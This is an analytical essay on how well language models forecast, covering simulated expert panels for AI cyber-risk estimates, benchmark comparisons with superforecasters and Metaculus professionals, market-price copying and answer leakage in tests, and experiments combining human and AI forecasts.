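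Murray and colleagues also measured what they call "coherence to consensus". An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has some reason to doubt that guess, so she should give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her guesses from the group average. Among the human experts, this correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, and the simulated experts did worse on average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the true value, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that an expert is accurate.

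SaferAI has no evidence on accuracy yet. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* acknowledges that nobody has checked the risk models against real incidents and calls such a check essential. An advantage of numerical estimates is that such a check can show them to be wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses don't rise that much, something is wrong with the model.

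### Predicting results that are already known

Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tried to test accuracy more directly. They aren't fully independent of SaferAI, because Fritz also co-authored its cyber report. An estimate of how likely a certain kind of attacker is to succeed is hard to check, because it is a rate under stated assumptions, and the outcome of a single attack is compatible with almost any rate. They therefore looked for similar quantities whose values they already knew. They also required estimates to improve when the panel received relevant evidence. In their view, failing either test would disqualify an estimator, while agreement with human experts only adds support.

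Lorenz and Fritz tested a panel of five personas on known quantities, the success rates of AI agents on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in open-source software). They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the rest, and asked for the missing number. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results.

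The models hadn't just memorised the answers. Their errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall Cybench scores without seeing any other results. On scores published after the models' training data ended, the panels did only slightly worse than on the full set.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the effect of evidence by removing the names of the agents and benchmarks. On Cybench, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A negative correlation isn't surprising, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so anyone who guesses near that average will tend to guess low when the hidden score is high. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement, while describing the benchmark added little by itself. The panel's skill therefore seems to consist largely of knowing which AI systems are better.

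That is useful knowledge, but the task was easier than the correlations suggest. On BountyBench, the average agent found about 3% of the flaws when it had to look for them and repaired about 58% when told where they were. Just predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the simulated panels' correlation was about 0.71.

The panels could also see other agents' scores. One persona estimated that GPT-4o would score around 30% on Cybench because it judged the model stronger than one that scored 22.5% and weaker than others that scored 38% and 60%. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents whose scores were shown, as a new frontier system often would be. The personas' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

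These tests measure accuracy in predicting what AI agents do on benchmarks. They don't show whether a simulated panel can estimate how many criminals would use such an agent or how much each attack would cost, the estimates on which SaferAI's two panels disagreed most.

### Simulated panels against human panels

For those quantities, the only available comparison was with human estimates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the simplest, two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker could produce working malicious software with increasingly capable AI systems. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5.0 points, so they must have differed from the other's by at least 11.6. When experts disagree this much, a simulated panel can look good or bad depending on which experts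 it is compared with.

In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts and most of the AI personas started from different figures. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was how AI help would change the average ransom. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all successful attacks, including those where the victim doesn't pay. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the average among victims who pay, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

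The briefing was ambiguous, and the personas' reading was defensible. $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest gap SaferAI found between its own panels. The same misunderstanding may well explain part of SaferAI's result, although Lorenz and Fritz used different models.

The discussion round made the misunderstanding worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had started from $550,000 and estimated a ransom of $575,000 with weak AI help. After a summary showed that its estimate was far above the others, it cut the figure to $275,000. Human Delphi panels face the same pressure to conform.

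Clearer wording didn't resolve the disagreement over how many attacks to expect. The table shows the median final estimates for the most capable AI system in the study, and the last row is the product of the two figures above it.

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

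Opus 4.1's estimates imply nearly 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's, so a developer could greatly change its risk estimate by choosing a different model to make it. Language models also don't always give lower estimates than people, although SaferAI's comparison might suggest they do.

The written rationales don't explain the difference. Both models' rationales included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the number of available targets, but their estimates differed widely. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and simulated rationales by the kinds of reasoning they contained, and found that these categories explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. A reviewer who reads a simulated expert's rationale may therefore learn little about why its estimate was 27 or 175.

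The choice of persona affected the estimates much less than the choice of model did. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave probabilities that differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the study of malicious software, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the average answer by only 2 or 3 points. Asking five personas is therefore closer to asking one expert five times than to asking a panel. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, since the final spread is too narrow.

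The last comparison was with a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Lorenz and Fritz then added newer measurements to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A model can update an old assessment in minutes, which is an advantage over a human panel, but we don't know whether the estimates moved by the right amount. The new measurements covered only a few years and differed from the earlier trend by fractions of a millimetre, while the model's median for 2300 under strong warming fell by more than 200 millimetres.

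### Many narrow questions or one direct question?

SaferAI asked human and simulated experts to estimate the individual factors, then used a formula to calculate the total. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, Fabien argued that it would be better to describe a new AI system to experts and ask them directly how much annual damage to expect. Jakub Krys of SaferAI defended asking narrow questions about each factor.

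Fabien's main objection is that the formula leaves out important effects. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more and governments may step in. Someone who answers the direct question can allow for these effects. He thinks missing one of them can add more error to an estimate than careful work on the individual factors removes.

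SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent, so they risk underestimating the damage if attacks are costlier in the futures where they are more common. Suppose, for example, that two futures are equally likely. In one, attacks pay badly, and there are 100 successful attacks that cost $100,000 each. In the other, they pay well, and there are 900 that cost $900,000 each. The expected damage is $410 million, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives 500 × $500,000, or $250 million. The simulation reduces this error somewhat by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert, so an expert who expects both more attacks and costlier ones still contributes some very high totals. Krys says that SaferAI could model the links between factors explicitly, but experts would then have to estimate even more numbers.

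Krys says experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research on expert elicitation supports breaking a problem into parts. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, as the ransom example shows, and with a broad question each could have a different scenario in mind. Defenders also can't tell from a single total which step of an attack to concentrate on. But he admits that the formula may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. SaferAI hasn't compared the two approaches, because it lacks the time and the money to pay experts.

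Krys also argued that experts reach a consensus more easily on narrow questions. Fabien seems right that this is a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree about the formula, and that using SaferAI's formula hides that disagreement.

Splitting up a question can also bias the answer. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* discusses the worry that estimates built from many premises come out too low, sometimes called the "multi-stage fallacy". Suppose a disaster requires five things to happen, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, which multiplies out to 33%. But once the first happens, the others may become much more likely. If each of the other four should then get a 95% chance, the right answer is 65%. SaferAI guards against this when estimating the steps of an attack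 by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, though estimators may not adjust their numbers enough.

Tetlock's experts made the opposite error when they split the possible break-up of Canada into alternative scenarios and gave them probabilities that added up to far more than 1. An event can look too unlikely when it is split into steps that must all happen, and too likely when it is split into different ways it could happen. A risk model that uses both kinds of split could be wrong in either direction.

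Researchers could ask a simulated panel both kinds of question at little expense and compare the totals. A large gap would show that the panel's answers were incoherent or that the formula was wrong, but not which total was more accurate. Halstead and Righetti found such a gap with human respondents in their study of computer worms. The direct answers implied far more extra damage from AI than the risk model did, and Halstead and Righetti gave the direct answers less weight.

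## Have AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters?

Simulated experts would deserve more trust if language models could match the best human forecasters on questions with known answers, but in 2023 they couldn't. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that attracted 843 people. On the 23 yes/no questions, GPT-4's mean Brier score was 0.20, while the median forecast of the human crowd scored 0.07. GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

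GPT-4 could not look up the news, so it relied on its training data and the background text that came with each question. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched news archives, and tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. Without search, the best of 14 models scored 0.208, against 0.149 for the platforms' human crowds. With search, better prompts and some extra training, the system scored 0.179, which closed about half the gap. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from questions on which the crowd was confident. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system did about as well as the crowd (0.238 against 0.240).

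In July 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 questions to 39 superforecasters, 500 members of the public and a range of language models for ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096 (lower is better), the public's scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The best model was therefore about as accurate as the public, even though it could see the crowd's current forecast on questions from prediction platforms. Without that help, the best model score was 0.136.

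### How a forecasting system works

The leading systems use ordinary language models inside a program that organises the research. Suppose the question is whether any US state will restrict new data centres before 1 September. The program first has a model split this into sub-questions, such as which legislatures are in session, which bills have passed a committee, and whether the governor would sign. It turns each sub-question into a web search, then discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models read the remaining articles, write out their reasoning and give probabilities, which the program combines into one forecast.

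The company Cassi AI built its system roughly this way, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. If a question comes from a prediction platform and Cassi's forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. xAI used a much simpler method, giving an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and some search and programming tools, then averaging eight of its forecasts. In January 2026 the two systems were tied for second place on ForecastBench, 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters, so the more complex method had no clear advantage.

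Both companies combine several forecasts because a single run can go badly wrong. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, ran his system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the system found that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had made it, then ended at 28% when the system found that WorldAtlas uses fixed images, which take longer to replace. The other runs found different evidence, and the average of all five was 57%. The site did not make the change in time, so the average was on the wrong side of 50%, but it was closer to the outcome than most of the individual runs.

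Murphy's system then corrects for systematic over- or underconfidence, using past forecasts with known outcomes. It also restricts each run's forecast to between 5% and 95%, to limit the damage from a confident mistake. This range is sensible on ordinary questions, but it rules out a forecast as low as the 0.3% that biosecurity experts gave for a large human-caused epidemic.

AI forecasters are fast and cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The outcome won't be known until 2040. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week.

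### Tests on past questions can leak the answers

Developers often test changes to their systems on questions that have already resolved, so that they don't have to wait months for results. They can keep the model from remembering the answers by choosing questions from after its training data ends. Keeping the answers out of its search results is harder, because a news site may update an old article without changing its date, and a search engine may rank pages by what later turned out to matter.

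Even the choice of practice dates can reveal the answer. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a question that opened on 17 April 2023 and asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May. The rocket lifted off on 20 April and the question immediately resolved as yes, but it could not have resolved as no until the deadline. If a tester spread five practice forecasts between the opening and the resolution, the dates would cluster early, which would suggest a yes. Halawi and colleagues therefore spaced the dates based on the scheduled close and dropped any that fell after the question had resolved.

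Lu (2025) concluded in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that the models of the time were still significantly worse than expert forecasters. Lu also checked whether filtering news by date kept out articles that revealed the outcomes. She collected news for 130 Metaculus questions on the day each one opened, and for another 334 she gathered it afterwards with a date filter. The models did not do significantly better on the 334 questions, which suggests that the filter let little through. Each article was also cut down to a summary of two or three sentences, which may have removed some leaks.

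Murphy used four defences: a date filter on the search engine, a second model that looked for leaks in the results, limits on the data tools, and a ban on pages that contain the answers. He estimates a residual leak rate of 1.5%. The effect on a system's score depends on whether that is a share of questions or of search results. If the answers to 1.5% of questions leak, a system that normally scores 0.10 would improve by about 0.0015, which hardly matters. If 1.5% of search results leak an answer, and the system reads 20 results for each question, about a quarter of the questions could be affected. In the worst case, that would improve the score by more than the 0.017 gap between the best systems and the superforecasters in January.

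Evidence that AI forecasters match the best humans is weaker when it comes from past questions than from live forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results on ForecastBench that are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but the questions had already resolved when the system answered them. The 2026 claims of parity are based on forecasts submitted before anyone knew the answers.

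### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench publishes a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated statistics, asking, for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each dataset question can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and include the platform's current forecast. AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before their forecasts are due.

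New AI systems keep joining the main ranking, each after a 50-day wait, but the human results haven't been updated since July 2024. The ranking uses difficulty-adjusted scores to compare the two.

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend and predicted parity for November, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity seems to have come slightly earlier than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16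 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

None of these p-values comes close to showing a difference, but they don't show equal skill either. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, yet it counts as much towards the overall score as their 521 results on dataset questions. With so few market questions, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in skill.

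The evidence is stronger for dataset questions, where 17 entries placed above the superforecasters in a provisional ranking. AI systems probably have their largest advantage on these questions because they can look up decades of inflation figures in seconds. The institute attached more importance to Cassi's result on market questions, where a named system had ranked above the superforecasters for the first time. Dominus calculates that Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), while the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). These intervals overlap almost completely, so Cassi's lead is very weak evidence that it forecasts market questions better than the superforecasters do.

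### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within about a week in *Not So Fast*, objecting mainly that the institute compared improving machines with a "frozen" human result from 2024. The difficulty adjustment corrects for how hard the questions are, but not for changes in the forecasters. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in the newsletter Telling the Future that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so superforecasters in 2026 may well be better than those of 2024. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

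Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and had little chance to update. This is only partly right, because although Karger and colleagues gave each superforecaster 20 questions to answer individually, about halfway through the nine days they let participants see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons. Still, the group did not have months to update, and the institute took a simple median instead of using the algorithm that had helped the Good Judgment Project win its tournament, so a full superforecasting team would probably have scored better.

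A reader of the October 2025 update by Bastani and colleagues complained that the benchmark favoured the human forecasters. It compared a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The criticism was fair for the early comparisons, but it applies less to systems such as Cassi's and xAI's, which combine several forecasts of their own.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who raised another objection, that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If twenty slightly inferior systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the superforecasters by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. This is a good reason to distrust a first place, including Cassi's on market questions. It weakens the broader claim less,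 because systems from three separate companies all came close.

Good Judgment's complaint about the market questions is also reasonable. The questions are supposed to test judgement about unusual events, but the institute's examples included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer mostly from climate data. Good Judgment would prefer questions chosen by real decision makers, with continual updating, and offered to take part in such a contest.

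In July, Good Judgment also pointed out that professional forecasters had beaten AI forecasters "by a large margin" in every Metaculus tournament until then. The margin almost disappeared in the next tournament, whose results Metaculus published in September.

### Are the systems copying the market?

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system could get a respectable score just by repeating it. The institute itself found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Anyone who forecasts well will often agree with a good market, so a high correlation doesn't prove copying. But Dominus found that in one anonymous entry near the top of the ranking, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price.

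The best way to judge the charge of copying is to calculate what a forecaster that only copied would score. The table shows the Brier Index scores that Dominus calculated for market questions in August 2026. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied | 70.9 |
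| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The charge that AI forecasters get their accuracy from the market price is largely correct for plain language models. Without the price, the institute's test models scored barely better than someone who always says 50%. With it they improved greatly, but they would have scored better still by copying it unchanged. Cassi scored well above what copying the price could have achieved. The superforecasters had the price too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi and the superforecasters therefore started from the same figure, and they improved on it by similar amounts.

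Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than "the price they were handed", and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running 527 tests at once. The calculation doesn't quite support that wording, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is how ForecastBench measures difficulty. The price supplied was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077, so some of the 442 may have beaten the price they were given. In a simpler count of the 273 entries on the published ranking, 88% scored no better than the due-date price, but only 75% scored no better than the one supplied.

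Dominus reports the institute's reply that the price on the due date is the right standard because systems in the main ranking can search the web. That is a good reason to use the price for scoring, but scoring against it doesn't show how many systems improved on the information they were given.

Dominus exempts Cassi and the superforecasters from the correction for multiple tests, on the grounds that others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, since there was only one human panel, but not for Cassi, which the institute singled out for topping a ranking based largely on the same questions. Cassi's apparent advantage over the market therefore probably includes some luck.

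Other comparisons with the market are less favourable to AI. Murphy built a forecaster without AI that copied the market price on market questions and used past frequencies on dataset questions. On 400 questions from autumn 2025, it scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Cassi's system of that time scored 70.8 and GPT-5 scored 70.2, neither significantly better. Only Murphy's own system did significantly better, at 73.3, but he tested it on past questions. The preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* concludes that superforecasters add far more information to the market price than the models do. It came out in June 2026, before the claim of parity, and covers frontier models rather than specialised systems such as Cassi's.

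Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system that by its own account "relied heavily on market-based trackers" did no better than the market. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. They were right, but a correct 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.006, where 0 is perfect. The Federal Reserve makes about eight of these decisions a year, and it would take many more to show that the difference was due to skill.

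### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, bots also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

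The win shows that a good bot can compete with strong human forecasters, but it is weak evidence that bots are better. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Partway through the summer contest, just two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and another of the spring's best bots had dropped to 40th. A bot is also more likely to win when bots make up more of the field. If thirty equally skilled contenders enter and ten are bots, a bot will win one Cup in three on average.

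The human entrants were volunteers, not necessarily the best available. The Cup also gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that reads the news all day has an advantage over a person who checks in once a week, even if the two would be equally accurate if they forecast at the same time. In Telling the Future, the forecaster who works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", although he has a commercial reason to celebrate them.

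Profits from prediction markets are similarly limited evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. That is hard to do by luck, but a program can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets before anyone else reacts. It only needs to be better than the people on the other side, who may know very little.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

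Metaculus' bot tournaments are a fairer test than the Cup. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots, most of them built by outsiders, forecast on 297 questions. Ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked ten bots for an AI team based on their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get in through good luck on the 99. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes/no questions and an average on numerical ones.

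The table shows the bot team's head-to-head score in each season that had a professional team, as listed in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
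| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap within a year. The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes/no questions, this would mean that the bots gave the actual outcomes between about 5% less probability than the professionals did and about 2% more, so a large human lead on such questions is now unlikely. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had given the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did.

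Yet nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring. Part of the explanation is that the bots did much better combined than alone. The top bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, compared with −1.25 for all ten bots combined. The individual ranking also adds up points over all the questions, which penalises bots that miss some. One of Preseen's bots came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score per question was higher than that of six of the professionals. That average is very uncertain with so few questions.

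Individual professionals' lead over individual bots shrank in the summer. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine. These results apply only to the best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the selected bots did in 2024, so a regulator couldn't assume an AI forecaster is good just because the best ones are.

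We can also work out how many questions it would take to establish that the professionals were really ahead in the spring. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of −1.25, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For it to just exclude zero, with the same average and the same variation between questions, the number needed is

99 × (3.62/1.25)² ≈ 830

Collecting 830 questions would take more than eight tournaments of the same size, or nearly three years at three a year, and the bots would have changed completely by then. Even 830 questions might not be enough. If the true gap is 1.25 points, about half of new samples that size would show a smaller average gap, and the interval would then include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 1,700 questions.

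The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the gap of 0.26, which implies a 95% interval from about −6.6 to 6.1. The summer contest alone therefore can't rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claimed that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. The matched contests are consistent with AI equalling top humans, at least for teams of the best bots, but provide no evidence that it beats them. The results also fit a prediction, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. If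 they are right, the bots' scores against the professionals should stay near zero as the models improve, whereas a clear and repeated lead for the bots on political questions would show that they are wrong.

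## Do people forecast better with AI help?

The best bots now forecast about as accurately as professionals, so a regulator might get better probabilities by using both. A person can consult an AI system before she answers, or the two can answer separately and an analyst can average their forecasts. Consulting the system may give her facts she had missed, but she may also adopt its mistakes. Answering separately keeps the two judgements independent, but a plain average gives a bad forecast as much weight as a good one.

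### When averaging helps

Suppose a person gives two events probabilities of 90% and 50%, an AI system gives them 50% and 90%, and both events happen. The person and the AI system each have a mean Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better). Each was confident about the event the other was unsure of, so averaging their forecasts gives 70% for both events and improves the score to 0.09.

Now suppose the system had said 90% for both events and the person 50% for both. The average is again 70% and scores 0.09, but the system alone would have scored 0.01. The same formula covers both cases:

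Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × mean squared difference between the forecasts

The average of two forecasters' predictions beats the better forecaster only if the mean squared difference between their predictions is more than twice the gap between their scores. If the two are equally good, averaging helps whenever they disagree, but if one is much worse, it helps only when they disagree by a very large amount.

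The analyst can also use unequal weights, but needs a record of both forecasters' accuracy to find a mix that helps. Suppose the system's mean squared error is 1, the person's is 5, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. An equal mix has an error of 1.5, which is worse than the system alone, but giving the person only a sixth of the weight reduces it to 0.83. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that any weighted mix of two independent judgements is on average more accurate than either alone.

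Combining human and AI forecasts has improved accuracy in some cases. *AIA Forecaster* reports that averaging its system's forecasts with the market's beat the market alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment where mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate, but the people differed more from one another.

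But people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, according to a 2024 meta-analysis cited in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own analysis suggests that combining them works best when they are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. The best bots and the Metaculus professionals have similar scores, so they meet the first condition, but those scores don't show whether they make different mistakes.

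### IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA tested both ways of combining people and machines in its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, a research programme that ended in May 2020. The programme's page lists two main contractors, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, with MITRE as a testing partner. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the university team's system, SAGE, and its results on 398 questions between April and November 2019.

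SAGE's machine forecasts came mainly from statistical models. For a question about a country's interest rate, the system found the past figures, extended the trend, and turned the result into a probability for each possible answer. About 45% of the questions had a suitable data series.

The team randomly assigned 547 paid online workers to three groups. The first group saw charts of past data, the second also saw a model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. The programme's testers ran a control group of 538 people, who had no charts or models, on a separate platform.

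SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398, on the older 0-to-2 scale. That is about 10% less error, the same improvement IARPA claims for the whole programme.

Very little of the improvement came from averaging in the machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a better way of combining the control group's forecasts would have produced 31% of the improvement. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's participants brought the total to 97%, and the machine forecasts supplied the remaining 3%. Some of those participants had seen a model's forecast, so the machines may also have contributed indirectly. But SAGE's winning entry also used the control group's forecasts, which gave it about twice as many people as the control, so a human-only system with 1,085 people might have closed part of the gap.

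Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need enough expertise to know when to use a model. When the team removed participants at random, accuracy fell less if the machine forecasts were included, so these forecasts were more valuable when people were scarce. Experts on AI risk are scarce too, but statistical models of this kind need long data series, which don't exist for AI catastrophes.

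### Good and bad assistants

Language models can discuss a question even when there is no data series to extrapolate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such discussion helps people forecast. In November 2023, the researchers asked participants to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. After exclusions, 991 participants remained.

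The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. Two ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, one with instructions to reason like a superforecaster and the other with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

People with the superforecasting assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the biased assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two assistant groups was not statistically significant, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For sea arrivals, the biased assistant's forecast was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant.

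A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network had a large effect on this result. Many people gave figures that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the biased assistant gave much higher figures. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analysis.

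Even then, the bad advice seems to have helped, probably because many people had so little idea of the right order of magnitude that even a poor estimate improved on their guesses. An expert would probably gain less. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much better or worse people would have done alone.

The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but may have made their median forecast worse, which is a concern for anyone who runs a panel. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant. People's own mistakes partly cancel out because they fall on both sides of the truth, but people who take the same bad advice tend to err in the same direction. With all six questions included, however, the biased assistant's group had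 the most accurate median, so the evidence is mixed.

### A pilot with newer models

Schoenegger and colleagues warn that the benefit of combining people with AI may be temporary. They compare forecasting with chess, where human help improved computers' play for about ten years, until computers became much stronger than people.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot study with more recent models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Small teams in Berkeley, California, made forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some with an AI model and some without, and each member gave a separate probability. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

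| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people who had AI averaged a score of about 0.136 (lower is better), barely better than the 0.147 of those without it. The models did much better on their own. Only the nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat the models' average, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

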